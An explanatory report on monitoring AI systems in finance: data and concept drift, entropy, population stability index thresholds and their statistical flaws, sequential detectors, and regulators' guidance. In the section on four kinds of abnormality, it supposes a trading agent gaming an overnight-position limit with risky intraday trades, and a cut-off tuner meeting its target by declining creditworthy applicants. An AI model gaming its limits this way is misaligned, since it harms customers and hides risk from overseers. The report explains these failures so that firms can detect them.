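# Detecting abnormal behaviour in AI systems that make financial decisions: drift measures, entropy metrics and their limits

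## What is monitored, and what counts as abnormal

Banks, lenders, insurers and trading firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which payments to stop and what to buy or sell. Most of these decisions rely on a model, a system fitted to past data that turns inputs into a score, forecast, text or decision. Some firms also run agents, AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools, such as placing an order. A model that did well in testing can do badly a year later because its data feeds, customers or software have changed. Firms therefore monitor models in use by collecting their inputs and outputs, computing measures from them and comparing the results with what they expected. This monitoring is part of model risk management, which also includes validating and auditing models.

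Behaviour is abnormal only in comparison with something else, usually a reference sample of data from the model's development or from an earlier period. The choice of period matters, because a bank's card payments in the week before Christmas look very odd beside those of October but ordinary beside those of the previous December. A firm can also compare behaviour with a fixed rule (such as no single order above £5 million), with what later happened to the loans and trades, or with what it wanted the system to do. A system can pass one of these comparisons and fail another on the same day.

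The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms' use of AI for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's news report on the findings, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators cautioned against treating these figures as a clean trend because the respondents and scope differed each time. Among the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. Of these 105 firms, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

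These firms probably use AI more than the sector as a whole. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another survey, from early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Firm size likely explains much of the gap, because large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones.

### Three running cases

A credit-scoring model at a consumer lender, for example, uses data from the application form and a credit bureau, such as income, existing debts, missed payments and length of credit history, to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The lender usually converts this probability into a score. Software approves or declines the loan by comparing the score with a cut-off, and an underwriter (a member of staff who assesses loans) reviews the cases near the cut-off. Lenders commonly treat a loan as in default once the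 borrower is 90 days behind, so even the earliest defaults appear more than three months after the loan is made. If the model predicts default within a year, the lender has to wait a year to know the outcomes of all the loans it approved. It never learns whether the applicants it declined would have defaulted.

Such models are in use, though the practice was still new when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described it. Some firms used gradient-boosted decision trees to pre-screen applicants, score applications, set prices and decide how much to put aside for losses. This technique adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

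The second system is a payment-fraud model at a bank. For each card payment or transfer, it receives the amount, payee, time, device, location and the customer's recent spending, and returns a probability of fraud within a fraction of a second. The payment system then lets the payment through, blocks it or asks the customer to confirm it, and analysts review some of the blocked payments. The bank typically learns of a fraudulent payment days later, when the customer notices and disputes it, or later still if the customer seldom reads their statements. As with a declined loan, the bank may never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Fraud detection is among the most common uses of AI in finance. The Bank of England reported that 64% of firms in the regulators' 2024 survey used AI for it or planned to.

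The last case is a trading agent built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one small piece (a token) after another. The agent receives prices, news, company filings, the firm's current positions and a written instruction about its task. Part of the text it produces is an order in a fixed format that states whether to buy or sell, which security and how many. A trader approves the order, or the firm's systems send it straight to the market. Some results, such as the price at which the order went through, arrive in seconds, while others, such as the profit or loss on the position, take weeks. Even the profit or loss is a noisy guide to the quality of the decision, because a foolish trade can make money in a rising market.

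This third case is still largely a prospect. DIGIT reported that no more than 9% of the firms in the 2026 survey had agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to have them within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a November 2026 *Financial Times* story. The case still matters because such an agent can go wrong in ways that a scoring model cannot, and a firm that wants to allow one has to decide beforehand how it would detect such failures.

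### Four kinds of abnormality

Suppose the lender's approval rate falls from 60% to 45% within a week. The fall could have at least four different causes, and the approval rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

The data may be faulty. For example, a supplier of income figures might start sending monthly amounts instead of annual ones. An applicant who earns £36,000 a year would then appear to earn £3,000 a year, and the model would decline the loan, as it should for someone with that income. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett et al., 2025), a review of 136 publications, lists the usual faults of this kind as wrong formats, missing values and corrupted records, which often come from missing input checks or bugs in the pipeline that carries data to the model.

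Or the world may have changed. Suppose a large employer closes, and the people who apply that week have lower incomes and more debt. The data are accurate and the model has not changed. The lower approval rate may be what the lender would want. In fraud, criminals also change their behaviour deliberately, trying smaller amounts or new payees when their payments are blocked.

The model itself may also change. The lender's staff may have retrained it or moved the cut-off. A supplier may have replaced the language model behind a trading agent while keeping the product's name, so that the same news and prices now lead to different orders. Some systems change without a new release. The Bank of England points out that advanced models can learn automatically from new input data, so their outputs shift over time.

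Finally, the system may be pursuing the wrong goal. If the lender lets an automatic process tune the cut-offs to achieve the lowest possible default rate, the process can do so by declining nearly everyone with a short credit history, including many people who would have repaid. A trading agent has more ways to meet its target that its owner didn't intend. An agent with a profit target and a limit on overnight positions might take very risky positions during the day and close them just before the limit applies. It would breach no rule, and its profits might look good for months.

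The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, raised this last danger in a consultation draft of June 2026. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports the FSB's concern that agents could act in ways that stray from a firm's intentions while staff are unaware or unable to step in quickly. The FSB lists degrading performance separately from unauthorised actions by agents. This distinction is useful because degradation implies an earlier, better state with which to compare the present one. A system that pursues the wrong goal may have done so since its first day, and then the reference sample contains the same behaviour and the comparison shows no change.

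The four causes also need different repairs. If a data feed is broken, the firm fixes it and reruns the affected decisions. If the world has changed, the firm refits the model or moves the cut-off. It reverses an unwanted change in the model by restoring the earlier version. If the objective is wrong, the firm has to stop the system and rewrite the objective. Restoring last month's model would not help applicants whose incomes are being divided by twelve in a broken feed. In practice, one cause can also lead to another. If a lender retrains its model on a month of corrupted incomes, the model will still be faulty after the feed is fixed.

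### Drift, delay and calibration

Changes in the world can cause data drift or concept drift. Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, P(x). For example, a lender that starts advertising to students may experience data drift because it receives more applications from people with short credit histories. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs x and the outcome y that the model predicts, P(y | x). It occurs if, for example, interest rates rise and borrowers default more often than borrowers with the same income, debts and history did before.

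To see why the difference matters, suppose the lender has two groups of borrowers, one with long credit histories and one with short ones, and the model's predictions are exactly right at the start.

| Situation | Share with short histories | Default rate, long histories | Default rate, short histories | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Data drift | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4.0% |
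| Concept drift | 20% | 3% | 8% | 4.0% |

Both kinds of drift raise the overall default rate by the same amount. Under data drift, the model's prediction for each borrower remains correct, but the lender has a riskier set of customers. Under concept drift, every prediction is too low, so the lender makes loans that it would have refused or priced higher had it known the true risk. A monitor that compares only the inputs with the reference sample detects the data drift but misses the concept drift, because the share of short histories stays at 20% in that case.

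In this example, concept drift has destroyed the model's calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a model is calibrated, about 2 in 100 of the applicants given a 2% probability of default do default. After the concept drift, 3 in 100 do. A model can be calibrated overall and still be useless for telling one applicant from another. For example, a model that assigned 2.8% to every applicant would have been perfectly calibrated overall at the start.

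A firm needs outcomes to check calibration, and these arrive late. Label delay is the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was right (in machine learning, a "label" is the true answer attached to a case). If the relation between income and default shifts in January, the lender goes on approving loans while it waits for outcomes. The first 90-day arrears on January's loans appear in the spring, and their one-year default rate is complete only in the following January.

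So firms watch proxies, which are quantities they can observe when the one that matters can't be observed in time. According to Naveed and colleagues, true labels are often unavailable while a system runs, so operators commonly estimate performance from data drift and from shifts in the predictions, which the review calls label drift. The calculation above shows the weakness of data drift as a proxy. Label drift would not have helped either, because the same model gives the same applicants the same scores as before.

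Proxies also produce false alarms, which are alerts raised when nothing is wrong. Some happen by chance. If a bank tests 200 input variables every day, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of tripping its threshold by luck, the bank will get two false alerts a day on average. Others are harder to classify. When the students apply, an alert about the inputs correctly signals that their distribution has changed, even though the model is no less accurate. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the firm set out to detect, so a false-alarm rate means little without the definition used.

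### Entropy and its three senses

Several newer proposals for monitoring use entropy as the proxy. Entropy in the strict sense, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For possible results with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is taken to base 2. If a model assigns a probability of 50% each to approval and refusal, the entropy is −(0.5 × −1) − (0.5 × −1), or 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If it assigns 99% to one and 1% to the other, the two terms are about 0.014 and 0.066, and the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If one result is certain, the entropy is zero. The maximum rises with the number of options, and four equally likely results give 2 bits.

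Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcomes they belong to. A model that assigns a 99% probability to approval and one that assigns 99% to refusal both have an entropy of 0.08 bits, though at most one of them can be right about a given applicant. Entropy also depends on which distribution is measured. If a lender's model approves half of all applicants and assigns near certainty to every decision, the entropy is close to zero for any single decision but 1 bit for the day's mix of decisions.

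"Entropy" has three senses in writing about AI monitoring, and authors do not always specify which they mean. The first is output entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, such as approve or decline, fraud or not fraud, or the next token. Semantic entropy, a variant for language models, is calculated after grouping several sampled answers by meaning. The second sense concerns a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. Spectral entropy, for instance, measures how many directions those activations use. The third is a loose sense meaning disorder, such as an agent's working memory filling up with stale or contradictory notes. That may be a real problem, but entropy cannot be calculated until someone specifies a probability distribution, and without one a dashboard figure labelled "entropy" could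 represent almost anything.

### Five views of what to watch

There are five main views on what a firm should monitor. The most established in lending is to track the distributions of inputs and scores, which are available immediately, and to summarise their movement in a figure such as the population stability index (PSI), a sum over bands that measures how far a current distribution has moved from the reference. A second view is that only results count, so a firm should judge a system by realised outcomes, by hard limits on what it may do and by how often people have to step in. A third is to measure output entropy, or how uncertain the system is about its own answers, on the theory that problems show up there before the outcomes are known. A fourth, more recent view is to look inside the system, at its activations, memory or working state, for disorder that has not yet affected its decisions.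 The fifth is to rely on records that someone outside the system can check, including by replay, which means rerunning a past decision on the same inputs to see whether it repeats.

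## The case for watching inputs and scores

Credit-risk staff watch inputs and scores mainly because these figures are available immediately. The figures let a lender check a model, to some extent, without waiting for outcomes, according to *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). On the day customers apply, the lender can compare their incomes, debts and scores with the development data. If the applicants differ a lot from the people in that data, the lender has reason to doubt the model's predictions before any loan has gone bad.

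The comparison is also easy to audit. It needs only the number of people in each band of a score or an input, so an auditor can repeat it in a spreadsheet years later. It works for any kind of model, including one bought from a supplier who keeps the workings secret. The risk consultant Marco Folpmers makes a similar case for the population stability index (PSI) in *Probability of Default* (2021), calling it easy to use and noting that supervisors such as the European Central Bank (ECB) favour it, though they rarely require it. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) list stability as one of four areas on which banks report for their default models, alongside the rating process, calibration and the ability to rank customers by risk. A high PSI may lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve, according to Yurdakul's *Statistical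 Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018).

Lenders have a financial reason to watch a model's inputs and scores. Many use scorecards, models that give an applicant points for each characteristic and add them up. A scorecard is slow and expensive to build (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020, *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*), so a lender prefers to keep one for as long as it still fits the applicants.

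### How the index works

The lender first cuts the range of scores into bands and records what share of the reference sample falls in each. It then counts the current applicants in the same bands. If qᵢ is the reference share of band i and pᵢ is the current share, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here is the calculation for a lender with five score bands.

| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ reference) | Product |
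|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | −0.05 | −0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 5 (safest) | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.052 |

Both factors are positive if a band has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so their product is never below zero and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. The last column also shows where the change happened. Four bands moved by five percentage points, but the riskiest band contributes most because five points is half its original size.

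The index is closely related to entropy. Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it usually changes if p and q trade places. Adding the two directions removes this asymmetry:

D(p‖q) + D(q‖p) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) − Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

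Adding the two directions gives the PSI, which in the example is 0.0267 + 0.0258 = 0.0525. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023), the statistician Harold Jeffreys described this sum in the 1940s. Lenders were using an entropy measure long before anyone proposed one for monitoring language models.

Shannon entropy by itself would be a poor substitute, because it does not depend on which band holds which share. If the shares of four bands go from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the entropy does not change, while the PSI is 0.91.

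The usual thresholds are for values calculated with natural logarithms, as in the table. A team that uses base-2 logarithms would get 0.076 for the same data, which is about 1.44 times as large, and would have to raise its thresholds by the same factor.

### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

Most lenders interpret the PSI with a rule of thumb. Below 0.1 they do nothing, between 0.1 and 0.25 they investigate, and above 0.25 they consider rebuilding the model. Potgieter and colleagues trace both the index's name and these thresholds to a 1994 textbook on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. Lewis offered the thresholds as part of an example, not as a statistical test, and later textbooks repeated them. They have no stated error rates and vary a little between sources. Minitab's software guide, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, puts a severe difference at 0.2.

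This rule gives the lender in the example no reason to investigate, even though its expected default rate may have risen by about a sixth. If the expected default rates in its five bands are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5%, the overall rate rises from 3.95% to 4.6%, which most lenders would want to know about. If the applicants had instead moved towards the safe end by the same amount, with shares of 10, 15, 35, 25 and 15%, the PSI would still have been 0.052, but the expected default rate would have fallen to 3.6%.

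Folpmers shows the same weakness in an example with ten rating grades. The three safest grades shrink from 44% of the portfolio to 36%, and most of the riskier grades grow, yet the PSI is only 0.0435, well below 0.1. The growth of grades 6 and 7 adds less to the PSI than the shrinkage of grades 1 and 2, although moves among risky grades matter more for losses and for the capital a bank must hold. A lender can easily remedy this by reporting the average predicted default rate beside the PSI.

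### Sample size and the number of bands

Two samples drawn from the same population will differ by chance, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. The expected size of this chance effect follows from a short approximation. When p and q are close, ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) is roughly (pᵢ − qᵢ) / qᵢ, and the PSI becomes

PSI ≈ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

For the five-band example this gives 0.056 instead of 0.052. The right-hand side is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, one of the oldest tests in statistics, divided by the sample size. Its behaviour under pure chance is well known. Yurdakul and his thesis supervisor, Joshua Naranjo, used this connection to show that with B bands, n people in one sample and m in the other, and no real change, the PSI is distributed approximately as

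(1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten bands there are nine degrees of freedom, and in Purdue University's *Critical Values for Chi-Square Distribution* the 95th percentile is 16.919. With 200 people in each sample, 1/n + 1/m is 0.01, so chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.17 one time in twenty. With 100,000 people in each, the corresponding figure is 0.0003.

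A fixed threshold can therefore flag chance variation in small samples and miss real shifts in large ones. Under the rule, a small business lender with 200 loans should investigate a PSI of 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. A card issuer with 100,000 applicants should ignore a PSI of 0.01, even though that is about 30 times what chance would explain. Minitab tells its users that the PSI tends to rise with sample size and that larger samples may justify higher thresholds, but the formula implies that chance variation produces smaller PSI values as samples grow.

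Potgieter and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a million samples for each case and counting how often the PSI reached 0.25, the level at which the model may need rebuilding.

| People in current sample | Bands | PSI reaches 0.25 when nothing has changed | PSI reaches 0.25 when the true PSI is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.3% | 25.4% |
| 50 | 10 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
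| 500 | 10 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

With 50 people and ten bands, a lender would be told to rebuild a good model almost a quarter of the time. Some portfolios are this small, such as loans to large companies.

The result for 500 people is less damning than Potgieter and colleagues suggest. They count it as a failure that the PSI almost never reaches 0.25 after a moderate shift, but the true PSI in that test is 0.1, so a more precise measurement should stay below 0.25. du Pisanie and Visagie ran a similar test with samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 people, and when nothing had changed, the PSI never reached 0.1. They see this as a flaw in the rule because the user can't control the false-alarm rate, but a practitioner could reply that having no false alarms is an advantage. In large samples, the old thresholds work as a crude limit on how much change a lender will tolerate, but there is no reason to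 choose 0.1 over, say, 0.03.

The PSI also depends on the number of bands. In another example from du Pisanie and Visagie, a scorecard starts with ten bands of 10% each, and the shares then change to 5, 15, 5, 15% and so on. The PSI is 0.275, high enough to reject the model. If the lender merges neighbouring bands into five, each still holds 20%, so the PSI is zero and the change is hidden. Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, raises the same objection and proposes a version that needs no bands.

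The PSI also becomes infinite if a band has people in one sample and none in the other, because the logarithm is then infinite. This happened in tests by du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, where a handful of people turned up in a band for very large debts that had been empty before. Some versions of the formula leave out bands that are empty in the current sample. In these versions, a band that shrinks from 10% to 0.1% adds 0.46 to the index, but one that shrinks from 10% to nothing adds zero. Merging small bands before the first calculation avoids both problems.

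### Better thresholds and other measures

The most direct reply to these criticisms is to keep the index and replace the threshold. In a 2023 review, du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to do this by simulation. The lender draws a simulated sample of the same size as its current one from the reference shares and calculates the PSI. It repeats this many thousands of times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The method works for any measure, needs no current data and adjusts automatically to the sample size and the number of bands.

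A significance test solves the problem for small samples but creates a new one for large samples, because it tests whether the two populations are exactly the same, which they never are. Du Pisanie and Visagie took ten bands that each held 10% of people and changed one to 9.5% and another to 10.5%. With 100,000 people, a test at the 5% level detected this change 99.99% of the time, though few lenders would want an alert for a change that small.

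Several researchers have therefore proposed measures with a tolerance. The simplest, from du Pisanie and Visagie, is the largest relative change in any band, |pᵢ − qᵢ| / qᵢ, which the lender compares with a limit it chooses, such as 20%. The lender can leave out bands whose applicants it would decline anyway. Because chance affects small samples more, the paper raises the limit for a 20% tolerance according to sample size. With ten bands, of which the lender accepts the best six, the limit is 43% for 1,000 people and 20.7% for a million.

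The 2023 review adds two more measures. One is a weighted average of effect sizes. It divides each band's change by √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)), so the result does not depend on the sample size. The other is the overlap, Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), which is the share of people who could stay in the same band if one distribution changed into the other. The overlap is the easiest measure to explain to a board.

Potgieter and colleagues propose the population resemblance statistic, which is the chi-squared approximation from earlier, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ, with two thresholds that depend on the sample size. The lender sets a tolerable shift δ for any one band and a larger shift, such as 2δ, that it considers serious. The thresholds divide results into green, amber and red, with a chosen error rate at each border.

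These measures disagree about the five-band example.

| Measure | Value | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.052 | Stable, below 0.1 |
| Largest relative change | 50% | Unstable with a 20% tolerance |
| Weighted effect size | 0.107 | Just above the suggested limit of 0.1 |
| Overlap | 90% | No agreed limit |
| Population resemblance statistic | 0.056 | Amber for 100 people, red for 1,000 |

To compare the measures, the 2023 review simulated a scorecard with ten characteristics and 10,000 customers. When nothing had changed, the PSI was at most 0.0017 and the overlap at least 98%. The review then moved 20% of customers from having no credit card elsewhere to having one, and 10% from two recent credit enquiries to none. The PSI was 0.20 for the first change and 0.095 for the second, so the rule of thumb would have missed the second. The other three measures picked up both. One of these, the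 largest relative change, also raised a false alarm about income, which had not changed, because one income band was so small that a few extra people made a big relative difference.

In the last test, six characteristics shifted by about five percentage points each, and the average predicted default rate rose from 9.9% to 10.7%. The highest finite PSI was 0.024, too low to count as notable under the rule of thumb. The overlap fell to about 95% for most of the six, as expected for shifts of that size. The effect-size measure flagged all six only with a limit of 0.05, half the value the review recommends. Because this limit has to change from one test to the next, it is hardly better founded than Lewis's.

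A fourth candidate, the population accuracy index by Ross Taplin and Clive Hunt, did worse in a toy example. It measures how much less certain a model's average prediction has become since development. The review compares three old values, −2, 1 and 1, with three new ones, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The two sets share no values, yet the index is 0.86, well inside the range that Taplin and Hunt regard as stable. The index is low because the new values are, on average, closer to the old average, where a fitted line's predictions are more certain.

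Potgieter and colleagues tested their statistic on anonymised portfolios from a South African financial firm. In one portfolio, 50 borrowers were split into five bands of ten, and the bands changed to 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.31, high enough to require a new model under the old rule, but the new statistic gave only an amber rating. In another, 10,000 customers were split into 20 bands of 500, and two bands shrank to 150 and 170. The PSI was 0.106, barely high enough for a closer look, but the new statistic gave a red rating. In both cases, the new statistic's rating seems more sensible than the old rule's.

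The recommended tolerance, δ, is less convincing. Potgieter and colleagues tie it to the sampling error of a band's share, so it shrinks as the sample grows. For the portfolio of 10,000 it is 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 customers in a band of 500. On another date the bands held between 440 and 572 customers, the PSI was 0.0045, and the statistic's rating was red. With slightly looser settings, the rating was amber. The statistic was meant to stop large lenders from chasing trivial shifts, but with the recommended setting it only partly does so.

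The paper gives a way to choose a tolerance based on expected losses. If the default rate within each band stays the same and no band's share moves by more than δ, the portfolio's expected default rate can't move by more than δ times the sum of the bands' default rates. In the five-band example the default rates sum to 23%, so a limit of five points per band keeps the change to at most 1.15 percentage points. The actual change was 0.68 points. A lender could therefore set δ according to the largest change in expected losses it is willing to accept.

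### Checking inputs as well as scores

A lender can apply the PSI to the final score or to each input, and the results can differ. Du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie (2022), in *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards*, simulated a base sample and then 1,000 later samples in which two of ten inputs had changed. The share of existing customers fell from 80% to 57%, and many more applicants had three recent credit enquiries. The average PSI was 0.256 for existing-customer status and 0.80 for the number of recent enquiries. Because the final score also depends on the eight unchanged inputs, the average PSI for the risk bands based on it was only 0.093, which the rule of thumb counts as no substantial change.

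Changes in different inputs can also cancel out in the score. In the 2023 test with credit cards and enquiries, one change made applicants look riskier and the other made them look safer. The average predicted default rate fell only from 9.9% to 9.7%, and the PSI of the score bands was 0.019. A lender that watched only the score would not have known that its applicants had changed.

Checks on single inputs miss changes in how inputs combine. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have low incomes and half have high debts, and at first the two are unrelated, so a quarter of applicants have both. Later, everyone with a low income also has high debts. Each input still splits 50–50 and has a PSI of zero, but the share of applicants with both has doubled. The score distribution would probably show this, because the model adds the two risks.

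Neither check identifies the cause of a change. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for its advertising, so everyone gains an enquiry. The PSI rises and the scores get worse, although nobody has become any riskier. The PSI would look the same if people really had started to seek more credit. An analyst has to find out which happened, and that still won't establish whether the drift has made decisions worse.

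The review also advises lenders to test an input's raw values as well as its bands. If incomes between £20,000 and £30,000 drift towards the top of that range, the share of people in each band doesn't change until some incomes pass £30,000.

### Distances that use the order of the bands

The PSI does not account for the order of the bands, so it does not distinguish between people moving to the next band and people moving to the far end of the scale. Two other measures take order into account in different ways.

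The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two samples in the proportion of people at or below the same score. In the five-band example, 30% of the reference sample and 40% of the current applicants are in the two riskiest bands. No other cumulative gap is as large, so the distance is 0.10.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that applicants would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For values on a single scale, it equals the total area between the two cumulative curves. In the same example, the gaps between the curves are 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and zero, which add up to 0.20, so applicants have moved a fifth of a band on average.

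The differences show up more clearly with ten bands that start at 10% each.

| Change | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein (in bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of people move from band 1 to band 2 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5% of people move from band 1 to band 10 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Odd bands fall to 5%, even bands rise to 15% | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Only the Wasserstein distance distinguishes the first two cases. The PSI is highest in the third, where many people have moved a short way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the same in all three because it measures only the largest gap between the cumulative distributions.

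The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has a well-known significance test, but both reviews of its use in lending are unenthusiastic. In the 2023 review, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test gives a p-value of 0.15%, a clear rejection. When Potgieter and colleagues applied the test to six snapshots of the portfolio with 10,000 customers, it returned red every time. The test also needs categories with a natural order, so it doesn't suit an input such as whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch. These objections are mostly to the test, so a lender can still use the distance itself with a tolerance.

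The Wasserstein distance is easy to interpret because it has the same units as the input. If it is £900 for income, the typical applicant's income has shifted by about that much. However, a few extreme values can dominate it. If one of 10,000 applicants mistypes an income of £36,000 as £36 million, the distance rises by about £3,600, while the PSI barely moves. This sensitivity may be just what a lender wants for finding data errors, but the lender would have to cap the extreme values before using the distance to judge whether its customers have changed.

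### Detectors that run continuously

All these measures compare two batches, so someone has to decide when a batch is complete. A lender that calculates the PSI once a month may learn of a broken data feed four weeks late. A bank whose payment-fraud model makes decisions every second can't wait that long. Sequential detectors update with each new value instead of waiting for a full batch.

The Page–Hinkley test keeps a running total. For each new value, it subtracts the average so far and a small allowance, then adds the rest to the total. It raises an alarm when the total has climbed more than a set amount above its lowest point. Say a bank has blocked about 2% of payments each hour for several weeks, and sets an allowance of 0.2 percentage points and an alarm level of 3. If the blocking rate jumps to 2.8%, each hour adds about 0.6, and the alarm comes in the sixth hour. A rise to 2.1% stays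 within the allowance, so the total doesn't build up. The test detects changes in only one direction, so the bank needs a second total to catch a fall.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does not need a fixed alarm level. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would allow, it reports a change and discards the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the basic version uses the limit

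√( ln(4w / a) / 2k ), with k = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, w is their sum and a is the accepted error rate. With 1,000 payments in each part and an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 11 percentage points. The bank's blocking rate could double from 2% to 4% without an alarm. With 100,000 payments in each part the limit falls to 1.3 points, and the detector would catch the doubling. Versions that take account of how much the values actually vary are more sensitive to changes in rare events.

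Both detectors usually track an average, so they can miss changes in the shape of a distribution. If a model starts giving very high and very low scores instead of moderate ones, the average may not change even though the PSI rises sharply. The detectors also work only on numbers. A fraud score is already a number, but for a trading agent that reads news, a firm would have to choose something countable, such as the share of buy orders or the average order size.

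Any method that keeps updating its reference has difficulty detecting slow drift. For example, a lender's share of applicants with short credit histories might rise from 20% to 44% over a year, two points a month. If the lender compares each month with the one before, the PSI never exceeds 0.003. Comparing the last month with the development sample gives a PSI of 0.27, above the level at which lenders consider a new model. ADWIN can fail similarly, because after each alarm it drops the old values and treats the new level as normal. A lender that wants to catch both sudden faults and slow drift has to keep the development sample as a permanent second reference.

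## The case for judging by outcomes, limits and human intervention

Supervisors count data drift among the things a firm should check, but their guidance focuses on what a system does and the results. Under this approach, a firm decides beforehand what results it will accept, compares the model's predictions with what happened, limits what the system can do without permission, and makes sure that people can stop it. This is attractive because the firm measures what it cares about. A lender has reason to worry if its borrowers default at twice the predicted rate, but not necessarily if its PSI is 0.3.

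### What supervisors ask for

The broadest text is the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation in June and in final form in October. It contains 12 voluntary practices. Four cover firm-wide governance and eight cover the management of individual systems, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The final version has more material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers than the draft.

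In the June draft, the FSB recommends that firms set performance thresholds before they see a system's outputs, where possible. Otherwise, a manager who has seen a default rate of 4.8% can usually find a reason to set the limit at 5%. The firm may only need more tests if results are mildly worrying, but it may have to rebuild or retire the model if they are poor. In the meantime, it can adjust the outputs or restrict the model to lower-risk decisions.

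Judging by outcomes is simplest for a model that predicts a number, such as a probability of default. A language model can give many acceptable answers to one request, so assessing it takes more human judgement. The FSB calls the assessment of agents an active area of research, because a firm must assess both whether the agent reached its goal and whether its actions along the way were appropriate. A trading agent's profit shows only whether it reached its goal.

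More specific expectations for large UK banks took effect in May 2024 under supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The statement applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA expects these banks to monitor models against set thresholds, revalidate them periodically, and restrict or adjust any that fall short.

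The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK firms treat their customers, does not plan to write AI-specific rules. Instead, its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, contacts with industry and live tests of AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas of focus: the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first rests on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that monitors only its model's inputs would therefore struggle to show that it complies. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

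India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), gives more practical detail in its June 2026 draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). Under the draft, a bank should validate every model independently, before and after deployment, even if the supplier has already certified it. The bank should also monitor data drift and concept drift, and define what a self-updating model may change without approval. If a supplier discloses too little about an AI model, the bank should consider limiting the model's use. The bank should not give a model that drives important decisions a much lower risk rating just because it is simple.

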